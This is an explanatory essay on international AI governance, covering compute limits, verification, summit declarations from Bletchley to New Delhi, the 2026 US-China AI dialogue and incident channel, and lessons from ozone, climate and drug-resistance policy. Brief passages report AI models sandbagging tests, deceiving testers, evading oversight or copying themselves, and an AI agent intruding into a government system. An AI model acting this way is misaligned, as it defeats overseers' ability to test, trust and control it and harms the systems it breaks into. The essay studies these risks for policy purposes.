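Algorithms are the largest gap, because a better training method can exist on a memory stick or in a researcher's head. If better methods halved the computation a given system needed each year, a system that once took 2,900 chips would take about 90 five years later. Uranium does not become easier to turn into a bomb nearly that fast. Scholefield and colleagues cite one treaty proposal that would review the limit at least once a year, and other researchers who think a review every couple of months may be necessary. Diplomats would struggle to keep up, since they needed a night of argument to settle a few words on autonomous weapons.

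A limit on training computation also leaves out small models and what a company does with a model after training it, such as letting copies of it do research or write software internally. Researchers disagree about whether the limit should count computation used to improve a model after its main training or to run it. Even if states agreed to count this computation, the risk would depend partly on what the model was allowed to do, which a count of operations does not record.

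Inspectors with full access to a model would still have trouble judging it. Small changes to the wording of a test can change the result considerably, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of some dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology, for example, may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Failing a test is weaker evidence of safety if models can recognise tests and deliberately do badly. Because passing does not prove that a model is dangerous, inspectors who rely on tests could accuse an innocent state, which cannot happen in Coe and Vaynman's model.

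### Is verification feasible?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, makes the most detailed case for optimism. It describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat several at once. If three fully independent methods each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, the cheat would escape all three one time in eight. But the paper acknowledges that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of these technologies, and that states or companies could abuse them. It also focuses on work that uses thousands of advanced chips, so it does little to address concerns about small models.

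Scholefield and colleagues think states could introduce some measures now and add others as research improves. This is sensible, but a weak first agreement would not persuade a state that believed a single hidden project could decide the balance of power. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, such a project has a very large *G*, so monitoring would have to be close to perfect.

Other sceptics think the main obstacle is political. Boudreaux and colleagues credit the non-proliferation treaty to the superpowers' shared interest, and argue that a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like. Jeffrey Ding adds that sharing complicated safety technology requires a good deal of trust, because sharing it can also expose sensitive information.

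Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should regulate what others do with AI rather than which systems they have. States might agree, for example, not to use AI agents against one another's hospitals or nuclear command systems. Such a rule would not require data centre inspections, but the victim of an attack would have to work out who was responsible. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that a state would discover a violation only after the damage was done. Such rules therefore suit misuse better than loss of control.

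## What governments have agreed on AI since 2023

No international agreement limits how capable an AI system a country may build. Since 2023 governments have signed summit declarations, created UN bodies and negotiated one treaty, on AI and human rights. The United States and China have also promised to tell each other about AI incidents. Hardly any of this is legally binding, but the wording is still useful evidence of which risks governments recognise, because diplomats argue over each phrase. When a danger named in one declaration is missing from the next, fewer governments probably wanted to include it.

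### Four summits

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because a system did not do what people intended. They were most worried about cyberattacks, biotechnology and disinformation. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies and meet again.

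In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU described the dangers more exactly. A model might give real help to somebody making chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers said that before the next summit they intended to propose thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. China attended but did not sign the statement. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu, separately promised to set their own thresholds and not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

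Ten countries and the EU also agreed in Seoul to connect their AI safety institutes. The resulting network first met in San Francisco that November, without China, and its members have since tested models together to make their results comparable. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from its name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that dealt mainly with unequal access, concentrated markets, jobs and energy use. The signatories praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul but did not repeat the warning of catastrophe. Governments did not announce any shared thresholds at the summit.

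The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, apparently for different reasons. The British government complained that it did not say enough about national security or how global governance would work in practice. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation and said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The two refusals therefore can't both be counted as a retreat from concern about AI.

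Both countries signed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, as did China. About 90 countries and international organisations endorsed it. The declaration is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI through wider access, training and scientific cooperation. On security, it favours voluntary measures led by industry. Companies' promises had also changed, and leading developers there offered to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages.

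| Declaration | Who signed | Risks it names | What the signatories promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control; disinformation, bias, threats to privacy | Shared research, national policies and further meetings |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | Help with chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Proposals for risk thresholds before the next summit |
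| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | Unequal access, concentrated markets, energy use, damage to information | Further cooperation, including on energy and jobs |
| New Delhi, 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the US, Britain and China | Mainly unequal access; security in general terms | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills and research |

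None of the four is legally binding.

### Less fear, or a different subject?

Judged by these texts, joint recognition of catastrophic risk peaked in Seoul and fell sharply afterwards. But a summit's host strongly influences its subject. Britain wanted to talk about extreme risks, France wanted investment in European AI, and India wanted poorer countries to have a share of the technology. A government that signed all three hosts' declarations may not have changed its views.

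The missing thresholds are stronger evidence of a retreat, because 27 governments had said they intended to propose them by a set date and did not. A change of host does not explain this, since they could have done the work elsewhere, for example through the network of institutes.

The Trump administration refused to sign the declaration in Paris but signed the one in New Delhi a year later. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He could still support the declaration because it required so little of its signatories, which suggests why the later declarations were acceptable.

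The only binding treaty also concerns other dangers. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it. Countries that ratify it must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention exempts national security and would not stop a company from training a system it could not control.

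Since then governments have put more effort into agreements about who will have access to AI and who will supply it. According to *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 members, and it soon had 37, mostly developing countries. Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips and minerals, has 26 members. The editorial compares the two groups with NATO and the Warsaw Pact but gives good reasons to doubt the comparison. Pax Silica is a non-binding declaration that does not oblige its members to defend anyone, and Kazakhstan belongs to both groups.

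### What happens at the United Nations

The main advantage of the UN's work on AI is that all 193 member states can take part. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them.

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American draft resolution on AI without a vote. It warns that badly designed or malicious AI could deepen inequality and bias, threaten privacy and make accidents more likely, but it does not warn of catastrophe as the Bletchley declaration did. In August 2025 the assembly created its scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and researchers. The first session is scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The dialogue's co-chairs write a summary of the discussion, so governments do not have to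 agree on a declaration. Like the 2024 resolution, the dialogue leaves out military AI.

The Security Council can discuss military matters and can bind every member state. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Council and warned that AI could be a danger to all, AP reported. The briefing does not oblige any state to act, and the United States, China or any of the other three permanent members could veto a binding resolution.

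Critics of the UN route think that consensus removes anything worth saying. Suppose each country independently has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a particular sentence, and one objection is enough to delete it. The sentence survives with probability 0.99^*n* among *n* countries, which is about 75 per cent for the 28 that signed at Bletchley and 14 per cent for all 193 UN members. These figures exaggerate the problem, because real objections are not independent and a small country will often give way. But the talks on autonomous weapons have shown how much a few determined governments can block when every country has to agree.

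One alternative is for fewer countries to negotiate, starting with those that have the most advanced AI. That would be less legitimate, because the results would affect people everywhere. It may also help less than its supporters expect. Only two governments had to agree on the US–China texts of 2026, yet those texts are vaguer about the danger than the Bletchley Declaration.

### How the United States and China began to talk

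American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. They held no second meeting while Joe Biden was president, but when Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the leaders' meeting.

The understanding required little of either country, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. It was also unverifiable, because no inspector could look inside the other side's nuclear command system. But unlike most of the summit declarations, it was specific enough that people could recognise a violation if they ever learned of one.

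Trump took up the subject of AI on a visit to Beijing in May 2026. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, promised a protocol on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". As with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, two great powers could share this aim without giving up anything themselves. Bessent added that the United States could hold such talks because it was ahead.

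In the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, however, the country that is behind is harder to persuade to stop. Bessent's remark is therefore a better explanation of why the Americans felt able to talk than of why China would agree to slow down.

The talks became more regular in September. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesman for China's commerce ministry calls this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, which explains how it could be a "first" two years after the Geneva talks. The officials in charge of AI safety talks are therefore the same ones who argue about tariffs and chips.

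### Two versions of one agreement

The White House published the results of the Washington summit late on 25 September, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its account the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on the news site ChinaTechNews, quotes the passages on AI from both. The passages match almost sentence for sentence, with a few differences, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording.

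| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

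The White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text kept the term "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI in general, not just for systems that surpass humans. An American promise to discuss the risks of "SI" therefore doesn't show that Washington expects AI to escape human control.

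Neither passage names any risk. The American fact sheet also does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Both governments had signed much more explicit warnings in 2023. But the September agreement, unlike the Bletchley Declaration, commits them to set up something that outsiders can check for.

The leaders also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). This matters for AI because a military commander may be the first person who has to decide whether a sudden network failure is an accident or an attack.

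### Did the November round take place?

The run-up was uneven. *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), a report by China's official news agency, Xinhua, describes a call on 6 November in which the Chinese side expressed "serious concern" about new American trade restrictions. The report does not mention AI.

Four days later Bessent set out what he expected from the dialogue, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two governments would compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and would open a direct line to warn each other of serious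 incidents. He also said nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

Testing before release was the most ambitious item. If American and Chinese evaluators used similar tests, each government could more easily believe the other's warnings. But the best tests also reveal what a country's models can do and where their safeguards fail, and Bessent did not explain how officials would share tests without revealing this information.

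Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called on the two countries to work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remained under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters that he and Xi thought some safeguards, "at least on a minimal basis", would be good. Asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, the Czech news site iDNES.cz reports in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

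The most specific result came out a day later, in a television interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he described a narrower agreement, under which neither side would launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first version could rule out drones that pick their own targets, while the second would allow thousands of them once a general had ordered the attack.

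No written statement from the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It covers far more than the 2024 Lima understanding on nuclear weapons but has a weaker basis, because both governments put the Lima understanding in writing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless somebody defines which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would then be involved in every decision without really making any of them. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the United States was still opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

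The November exchange may have been the leaders' conversation, or officials may have planned a separate one. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had confirmed the next round for the 27th and were preparing for it through the trade consultations. Neither a meeting of officials that day nor any progress on the incident channel has been confirmed. The only known results from November are Xi's and Trump's general remarks and Bessent's account of an unwritten understanding.

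### What an incident channel needs

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, described the problem the US-China channel is meant to solve. If AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American systems, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack. An American agent had already broken into a government system in Australia, a US ally. The same intrusion in China could look like espionage or preparation for war.

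A government can pass on a warning only if it has received one. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's broadcaster, that the United States and China would first need rules requiring the main AI companies to report serious incidents. OpenAI did not take responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face until five days after Hugging Face announced it. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, China could have spent those five days asking the US government about an attack that American officials knew nothing about.

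No federal law in the United States yet requires AI companies to report such incidents. California has required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office since January 2026, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is far too long for a channel meant to prevent retaliation. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but this rule might not cover a model that deceived its testers without breaking into anything.

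The two governments then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and suggestions differ. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Before the Washington summit, American officials proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan.

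These thresholds would lead to different decisions in a case like Australia's. An agent that looked through a government health portal and damaged nothing would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Whether it met the American one would depend on what the data contained. A low threshold produces so many messages that officials stop reading them carefully, and a high one delays the warning until after the harm. The asteroid warning network can publish a simple rule because astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact. No comparable calculation exists for AI, so officials would have to use a list of examples and a good deal of judgement.

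The channel also needs people on both sides who will answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused, even though the two ministries had had a telephone link since 2008. Triolo expects both governments to need permanent technical staff for an AI channel, perhaps in their existing AI safety bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should go quickly to the two leaders. Neither government specified in its September text who will operate the channel. Bessent and He lead the talks, but a Treasury secretary would be an odd contact for an urgent call about a misbehaving AI agent.

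Even a prompt message might not be believed, because a state that had attacked on purpose could also call it an accident. Records of the agent's instructions and actions would be more convincing, but would expose the company's methods and perhaps a weakness in its systems. The same trade-off makes inspections difficult, although here a government can choose which records to hand over after each incident. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

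### Is the channel a beginning?

Supporters often compare the AI channel with the hotline of 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, messages between Washington and Moscow had sometimes taken many hours to arrive, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teletype link. Less than seven weeks later, they signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, want the two countries involved in the AI channel to get into the habit of talking before an AI emergency occurs.

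The hotline made it easier to survive an arms race, and a good AI channel might do the same, but the comparison supports a more modest hope than some people draw from it. The hotline did not produce the test ban, which the two sides had been negotiating since 1958, or slow the building of weapons. The Soviet Union's stockpile grew from about 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

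Others think Washington and Beijing have already agreed to about as much as they can. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested in a panel discussion reported by VOA that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up, so it has a reason to keep racing. Chan expects no "grand bargain" or arms control treaty for AI in the foreseeable future. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, which fits this view.

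McGuire's reading is plausible, but people have been wrong about such limits before. In early 2025 few would have expected this administration to set up any dialogue with China on AI risks. A serious incident, or a large change in who is ahead, could move the limit again in either direction.

A third view is that the channel is a substitute for restraint, letting both leaders show concern while their countries' companies go on building more capable systems. Statements by American officials lend support to this view. Kratsios welcomed the dialogue but said it could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports, and Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. Some Democrats want far more restraint. Representative Yassamin Ansari, for example, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

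But the channel is a substitute for limits only if the two governments would have been willing to accept limits without it, and there is little sign that they were. Its critics make a stronger point when they say that it deals with accidents after they happen. If an AI system escaped human control completely, the governments could tell each other by telephone, but neither would have a way to stop the system as a result.

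The two governments' actions over the next few months should be better evidence than the comparison with 1963 of whether they mean the channel to work. If they do, they would define what counts as an incident, appoint people to answer messages and make their companies report quickly. None of these steps requires either country to slow its AI development. Most of the work is domestic, so lack of trust would be a poor excuse for not doing it.

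## AI compared with ozone loss, climate change and drug-resistant infections

Chemists warned in 1974 that common industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit the gases 13 years later. Warnings about climate change and drug-resistant infections are older, but emissions are still rising and resistance is still spreading. All three dangers built up slowly, so slowness alone cannot explain why governments dealt with one and largely neglected the other two.

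### Why slow dangers get attention late

Researchers who study emergencies call this kind of danger a creeping crisis. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, define it as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and across places. Smaller events foreshadow it, attention to it comes and goes, and the authorities do too little about it.

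Part of the problem is that each small event looks manageable, and handling it well can let the underlying cause get worse. When a hospital contains an outbreak of a resistant infection, for example, press coverage fades and doctors go on prescribing as before.

Boin and colleagues argue that a society may recognise a creeping crisis and still choose to live with it, because many people depend on its cause, such as cheap antibiotics or petrol cars. Officials may also keep quiet because admitting that a problem has grown for years would lead people to ask why they did not act sooner. American doctors described the first AIDS cases in 1981, but the Reagan administration began to treat the disease as a full-blown crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985.

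The definition of a creeping crisis includes an inadequate response, so it excludes slow dangers that governments handle in time. A study of creeping crises alone will therefore find failure in every case and cannot show whether slowness caused it. Boin and colleagues list successful management as a question for further research, and ozone loss is an obvious case to study.

### Voters reward relief but not prevention

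Elected leaders have another reason to wait. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in 3,141 American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief but not, on average, where it had spent more on preparing for disasters.

In their main estimate, the gain in percentage points when relief rises from *x* to *y* dollars per person is

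0.454 × [ln(1 + *y*) − ln(1 + *x*)].

Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person adds about 0.77 points to the party's share of a county's vote. Nationally, that is about $27,000 of relief for each extra vote.

Preparedness was a much better use of money than relief. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one presidential term and about $15 in total. Yet in the years before the 2000 election the government spent $34.50 per person on relief and $1.59 on preparedness. By their calculation, spending one more dollar per person on preparedness would have cost $291 million and left the country about $4 billion better off. They acknowledge that each further dollar would probably save less, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. The estimate is based on floods, storms and similar disasters, so it doesn't support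 conclusions about pandemics or AI.

Voters were short-sighted, but they did not respond more strongly to relief in the year before an election than to relief over three years. They rewarded relief only when it came as payments to individuals, not as collective help such as clearing debris. This suggests that people value money they receive more than services they share. This preference does not fully explain their indifference to preparedness, though only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little for a good test.

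Ignorance may be another cause. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports Michael Bechtel's finding that Americans oppose preparedness spending because they lack information about its advantages, not because they lack experience of disasters. Better information might therefore change their minds, but nobody has a figure like the $15 for AI.

Voters and governments sometimes pay for prevention after a disaster somewhere else. In January 2005 experts called the flood danger in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood control in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans.

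### Ozone

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, but Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

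The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. In March 1985, governments signed a framework treaty in Vienna that set no limits, and two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, who had been the chief American negotiator, writes in *Contrasting approaches* (1999) that the protocol took effect within 15 months.

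Members then tightened the treaty repeatedly. In 1990 they agreed to end the use of CFCs and created a fund to help poorer countries do so. According to an essay on the website The Option Space, ozone-depleting substances have fallen by 98 per cent worldwide since 1990. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

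The shock of the ozone hole played a smaller part in the response to ozone loss than people often say. American regulation and the Vienna treaty both came before the hole was reported. The negotiators in 1987 did not take the hole into account, because scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it.

The Option Space credits preparation instead, including profitable substitutes that the chemical company DuPont had already developed. This slightly overstates how ready the substitutes were. DuPont said in 1986 that it could have them in about five years if regulation created a market for them, so the prospect of a treaty helped to produce the substitutes that made the treaty cheap to carry out.

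### Climate change

Scientific advisers told President Lyndon Johnson in 1965 that carbon dioxide from burning fuel could noticeably change the climate by the year 2000. Scientists held the first World Climate Conference in Geneva in 1979, and governments set up the IPCC in 1988 to assess the evidence. Governments formally accepted the danger in 1992, in a convention that committed them to avoid dangerous interference with the climate but set no binding limits on emissions.

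The targets that followed had little effect. Participants at a 1988 conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that emissions instead rose 32 per cent by 2004. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg had individually promised to meet the target, and all four missed it.

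The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrial countries legally binding emissions limits that averaged a cut of about 5 per cent. The United States never ratified it. Canada did, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent above its limit. China and India joined because the treaty did not require them to cut emissions, and Russia joined because its limit was well above its actual emissions. Barrett argues that a climate treaty must get countries to join, get them to comply, and require large cuts, all at once. Kyoto did none of these, and relaxing its terms to attract members weakened it.

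Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. Nearly every country joined, though the United States left for the second time in January 2026. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990. Still, in 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, down from 3 to 3.5°C when countries adopted the agreement.

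Cheaper technology probably explains more of that improvement than any treaty does. Second Thoughts' 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* notes that solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they do now. Governments helped lower the price by subsidising research and early buyers.

### Drug-resistant infections

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his Nobel lecture in December 1945 that people who took too little of it would breed resistant bacteria. He imagined a man who treats his sore throat with too small a dose and infects his wife, who dies because penicillin no longer works against the bacteria. By 1948, more than half the samples of one common bacterium at a London hospital were resistant.

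For the next two decades companies kept discovering new antibiotics, so doctors could usually switch to another drug. Boin and colleagues describe this pattern, in which treating the symptom well draws attention away from the cause. *Understanding the Creeping Crisis*, a book they later edited, includes a case study of antimicrobial resistance.

Governments accepted the problem in stages. Britain restricted some antibiotics in animal feed after an expert report in 1969. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a global action plan on drug resistance in 2015, and the UN General Assembly approved its first political declaration on it in 2016, 71 years after Fleming's lecture. A second declaration in 2024 set a target of cutting deaths associated with resistant bacteria by 10 per cent by 2030, from nearly 5 million in 2019. Negotiators dropped a proposed target of cutting the use of antimicrobial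 drugs on farms by 30 per cent.

Neither declaration is legally binding, and neither has yet shown a worldwide effect. WHO reported in 2025 that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 were resistant to antibiotics. The harm is easy to overlook because a death certificate may record pneumonia without mentioning that the drugs failed.

### A sudden disaster and a limited agreement

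The harm from COVID-19, by contrast, was sudden and visible everywhere. WHO estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021. Governments still did not respond with a strong treaty, which suggests that the slowness of harm is not the main obstacle to cooperation.

Governments had warning of pandemic risk from earlier outbreaks. After SARS spread between countries in 2003, WHO's members strengthened their duty to report outbreaks. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 led to more calls for coordination but no new binding agreement. Governments decided to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021 and adopted one in May 2025.

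The Option Space lists three limits of the WHO pandemic agreement: WHO cannot enforce it, the United States takes no part, and members left open how countries would share dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they settle that last question in an annex, which they aimed to finish by May 2026. It then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

In negotiations over the unfinished annex, poorer countries want vaccines in return for the virus samples they provide, while countries with large drug companies are wary of promising them. During the pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine supply. Everybody could see the disease was dangerous, but that did not settle who should pay or who should be treated first.

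### How long recognition took

| Danger | Early warning | Official acceptance | Main agreements | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | 1974 | 1978, with the American ban on most CFC spray cans | 1985 and 1987 | Use down about 98%; the ozone layer is recovering |
| Climate change | 1965 or 1979 | 1988 to 1992 | 1992, 1997 and 2015 | Emissions still rising; lower forecasts of warming |
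| Drug-resistant infections | 1945 | 1969 in Britain, 2015 at WHO | 2016 and 2024 | None visible worldwide |
| Pandemics | 2003, with SARS | 2005 | 2005 and 2025 | Too early to judge the 2025 agreement |
| Loss of control of AI | 1951 | 2023 | Non-binding declarations | None on how capable systems may become |

The starting date for AI is when the British mathematician Alan Turing said in a lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Official acceptance took 72 years from that lecture, but less than a year from the release of ChatGPT. The other starting dates are also debatable, since a Swedish chemist calculated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896.

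A fairer starting point is when specialists could explain how the harm would happen and test that explanation. Molina and Rowland's explanation of ozone loss met that standard from the beginning. Researchers have shown AI systems deceiving their testers and evading controls, but they still disagree about whether this would lead to a lasting loss of control. By that measure, governments recognised the danger from AI unusually early, though they have agreed to very little as a result.

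### Vulnerability and the cost of acting

States that agree a danger is real may still want different things done about it. *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 1994) explains states' positions by how badly the problem would hurt them and how much it would cost them to reduce it, measured as a share of national income.

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
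|---|---|---|
| **Low cost of acting** | Bystander | Pusher, which demands strict rules |
| **High cost of acting** | Dragger, which resists them | Intermediate |

The theory has a mixed record. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, report that it largely predicted how countries behaved over ozone. For acid rain in Europe, it predicted only the pushers' behaviour well. Ian Rowlands tested it on climate policy and found that 11 of 24 countries behaved as expected. Random guessing among the three responses he allowed would have got about eight right, so this is weak support.

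Leaders respond to how vulnerable they believe their country is, and new evidence can change that belief quickly. West Germany reversed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly their own forests had suffered. The cost of acting can also change, as it did when substitutes for CFCs appeared.

*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2008) argues that the United States accepted the Montreal Protocol on ozone but rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate because of how it perceived their costs and benefits. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that limiting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion. It put the benefits, mainly from preventing skin cancer over more than a century, at about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion with the treaty. The expected benefits of acting alone were therefore about 65 times the cost, which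 helps explain why the Reagan administration, though hostile to regulation, wanted a strong treaty.

The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States more than $300 billion and bring it about $12 billion in benefits.

Britain took the opposite positions. It was reluctant to limit ozone-depleting substances but supported limits on greenhouse gases, as Orszag and Dinan (2008) point out in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*. A general national attitude to the environment can't explain why each country supported one set of limits and resisted the other, but different costs could.

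The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw objected that Sunstein's comparison plays down differences between ozone loss and climate change and relies too much on cost-benefit analysis. The objection to cost-benefit analysis is fair for climate change, where the result depends heavily on how much weight an economist gives to people not yet born. It matters less for ozone, where the estimated benefits were 65 times the costs and would still exceed them even if the estimates were very wrong.

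### Why everybody joined the ozone treaty

Nearly every other country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and America's interests do not explain why. Scott Barrett's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009) gives much of the credit to credible sanctions and good enforcement. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. Once most large markets belonged, a country that stayed out lost customers and suppliers, and a company could not escape the rules by moving to such a country. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, called these trade restrictions novel and also singled out the fund for poorer members.

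A credible threat may never have to be carried out. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, which the World Trade Organization judged illegal. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, such as citrus fruit from Florida, and President George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. Barrett uses the episode to illustrate the kind of credible threat that the Kyoto Protocol lacked.

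Economists have disputed whether even the Montreal Protocol cut emissions much beyond what countries would have cut anyway. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* compares emissions under the treaty with the path they were on when each country managed its own, and concludes that the treaty had a real effect. The countries that acted first probably did so out of self-interest, and the sanctions and money then brought in those with less to gain.

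### Where AI fits

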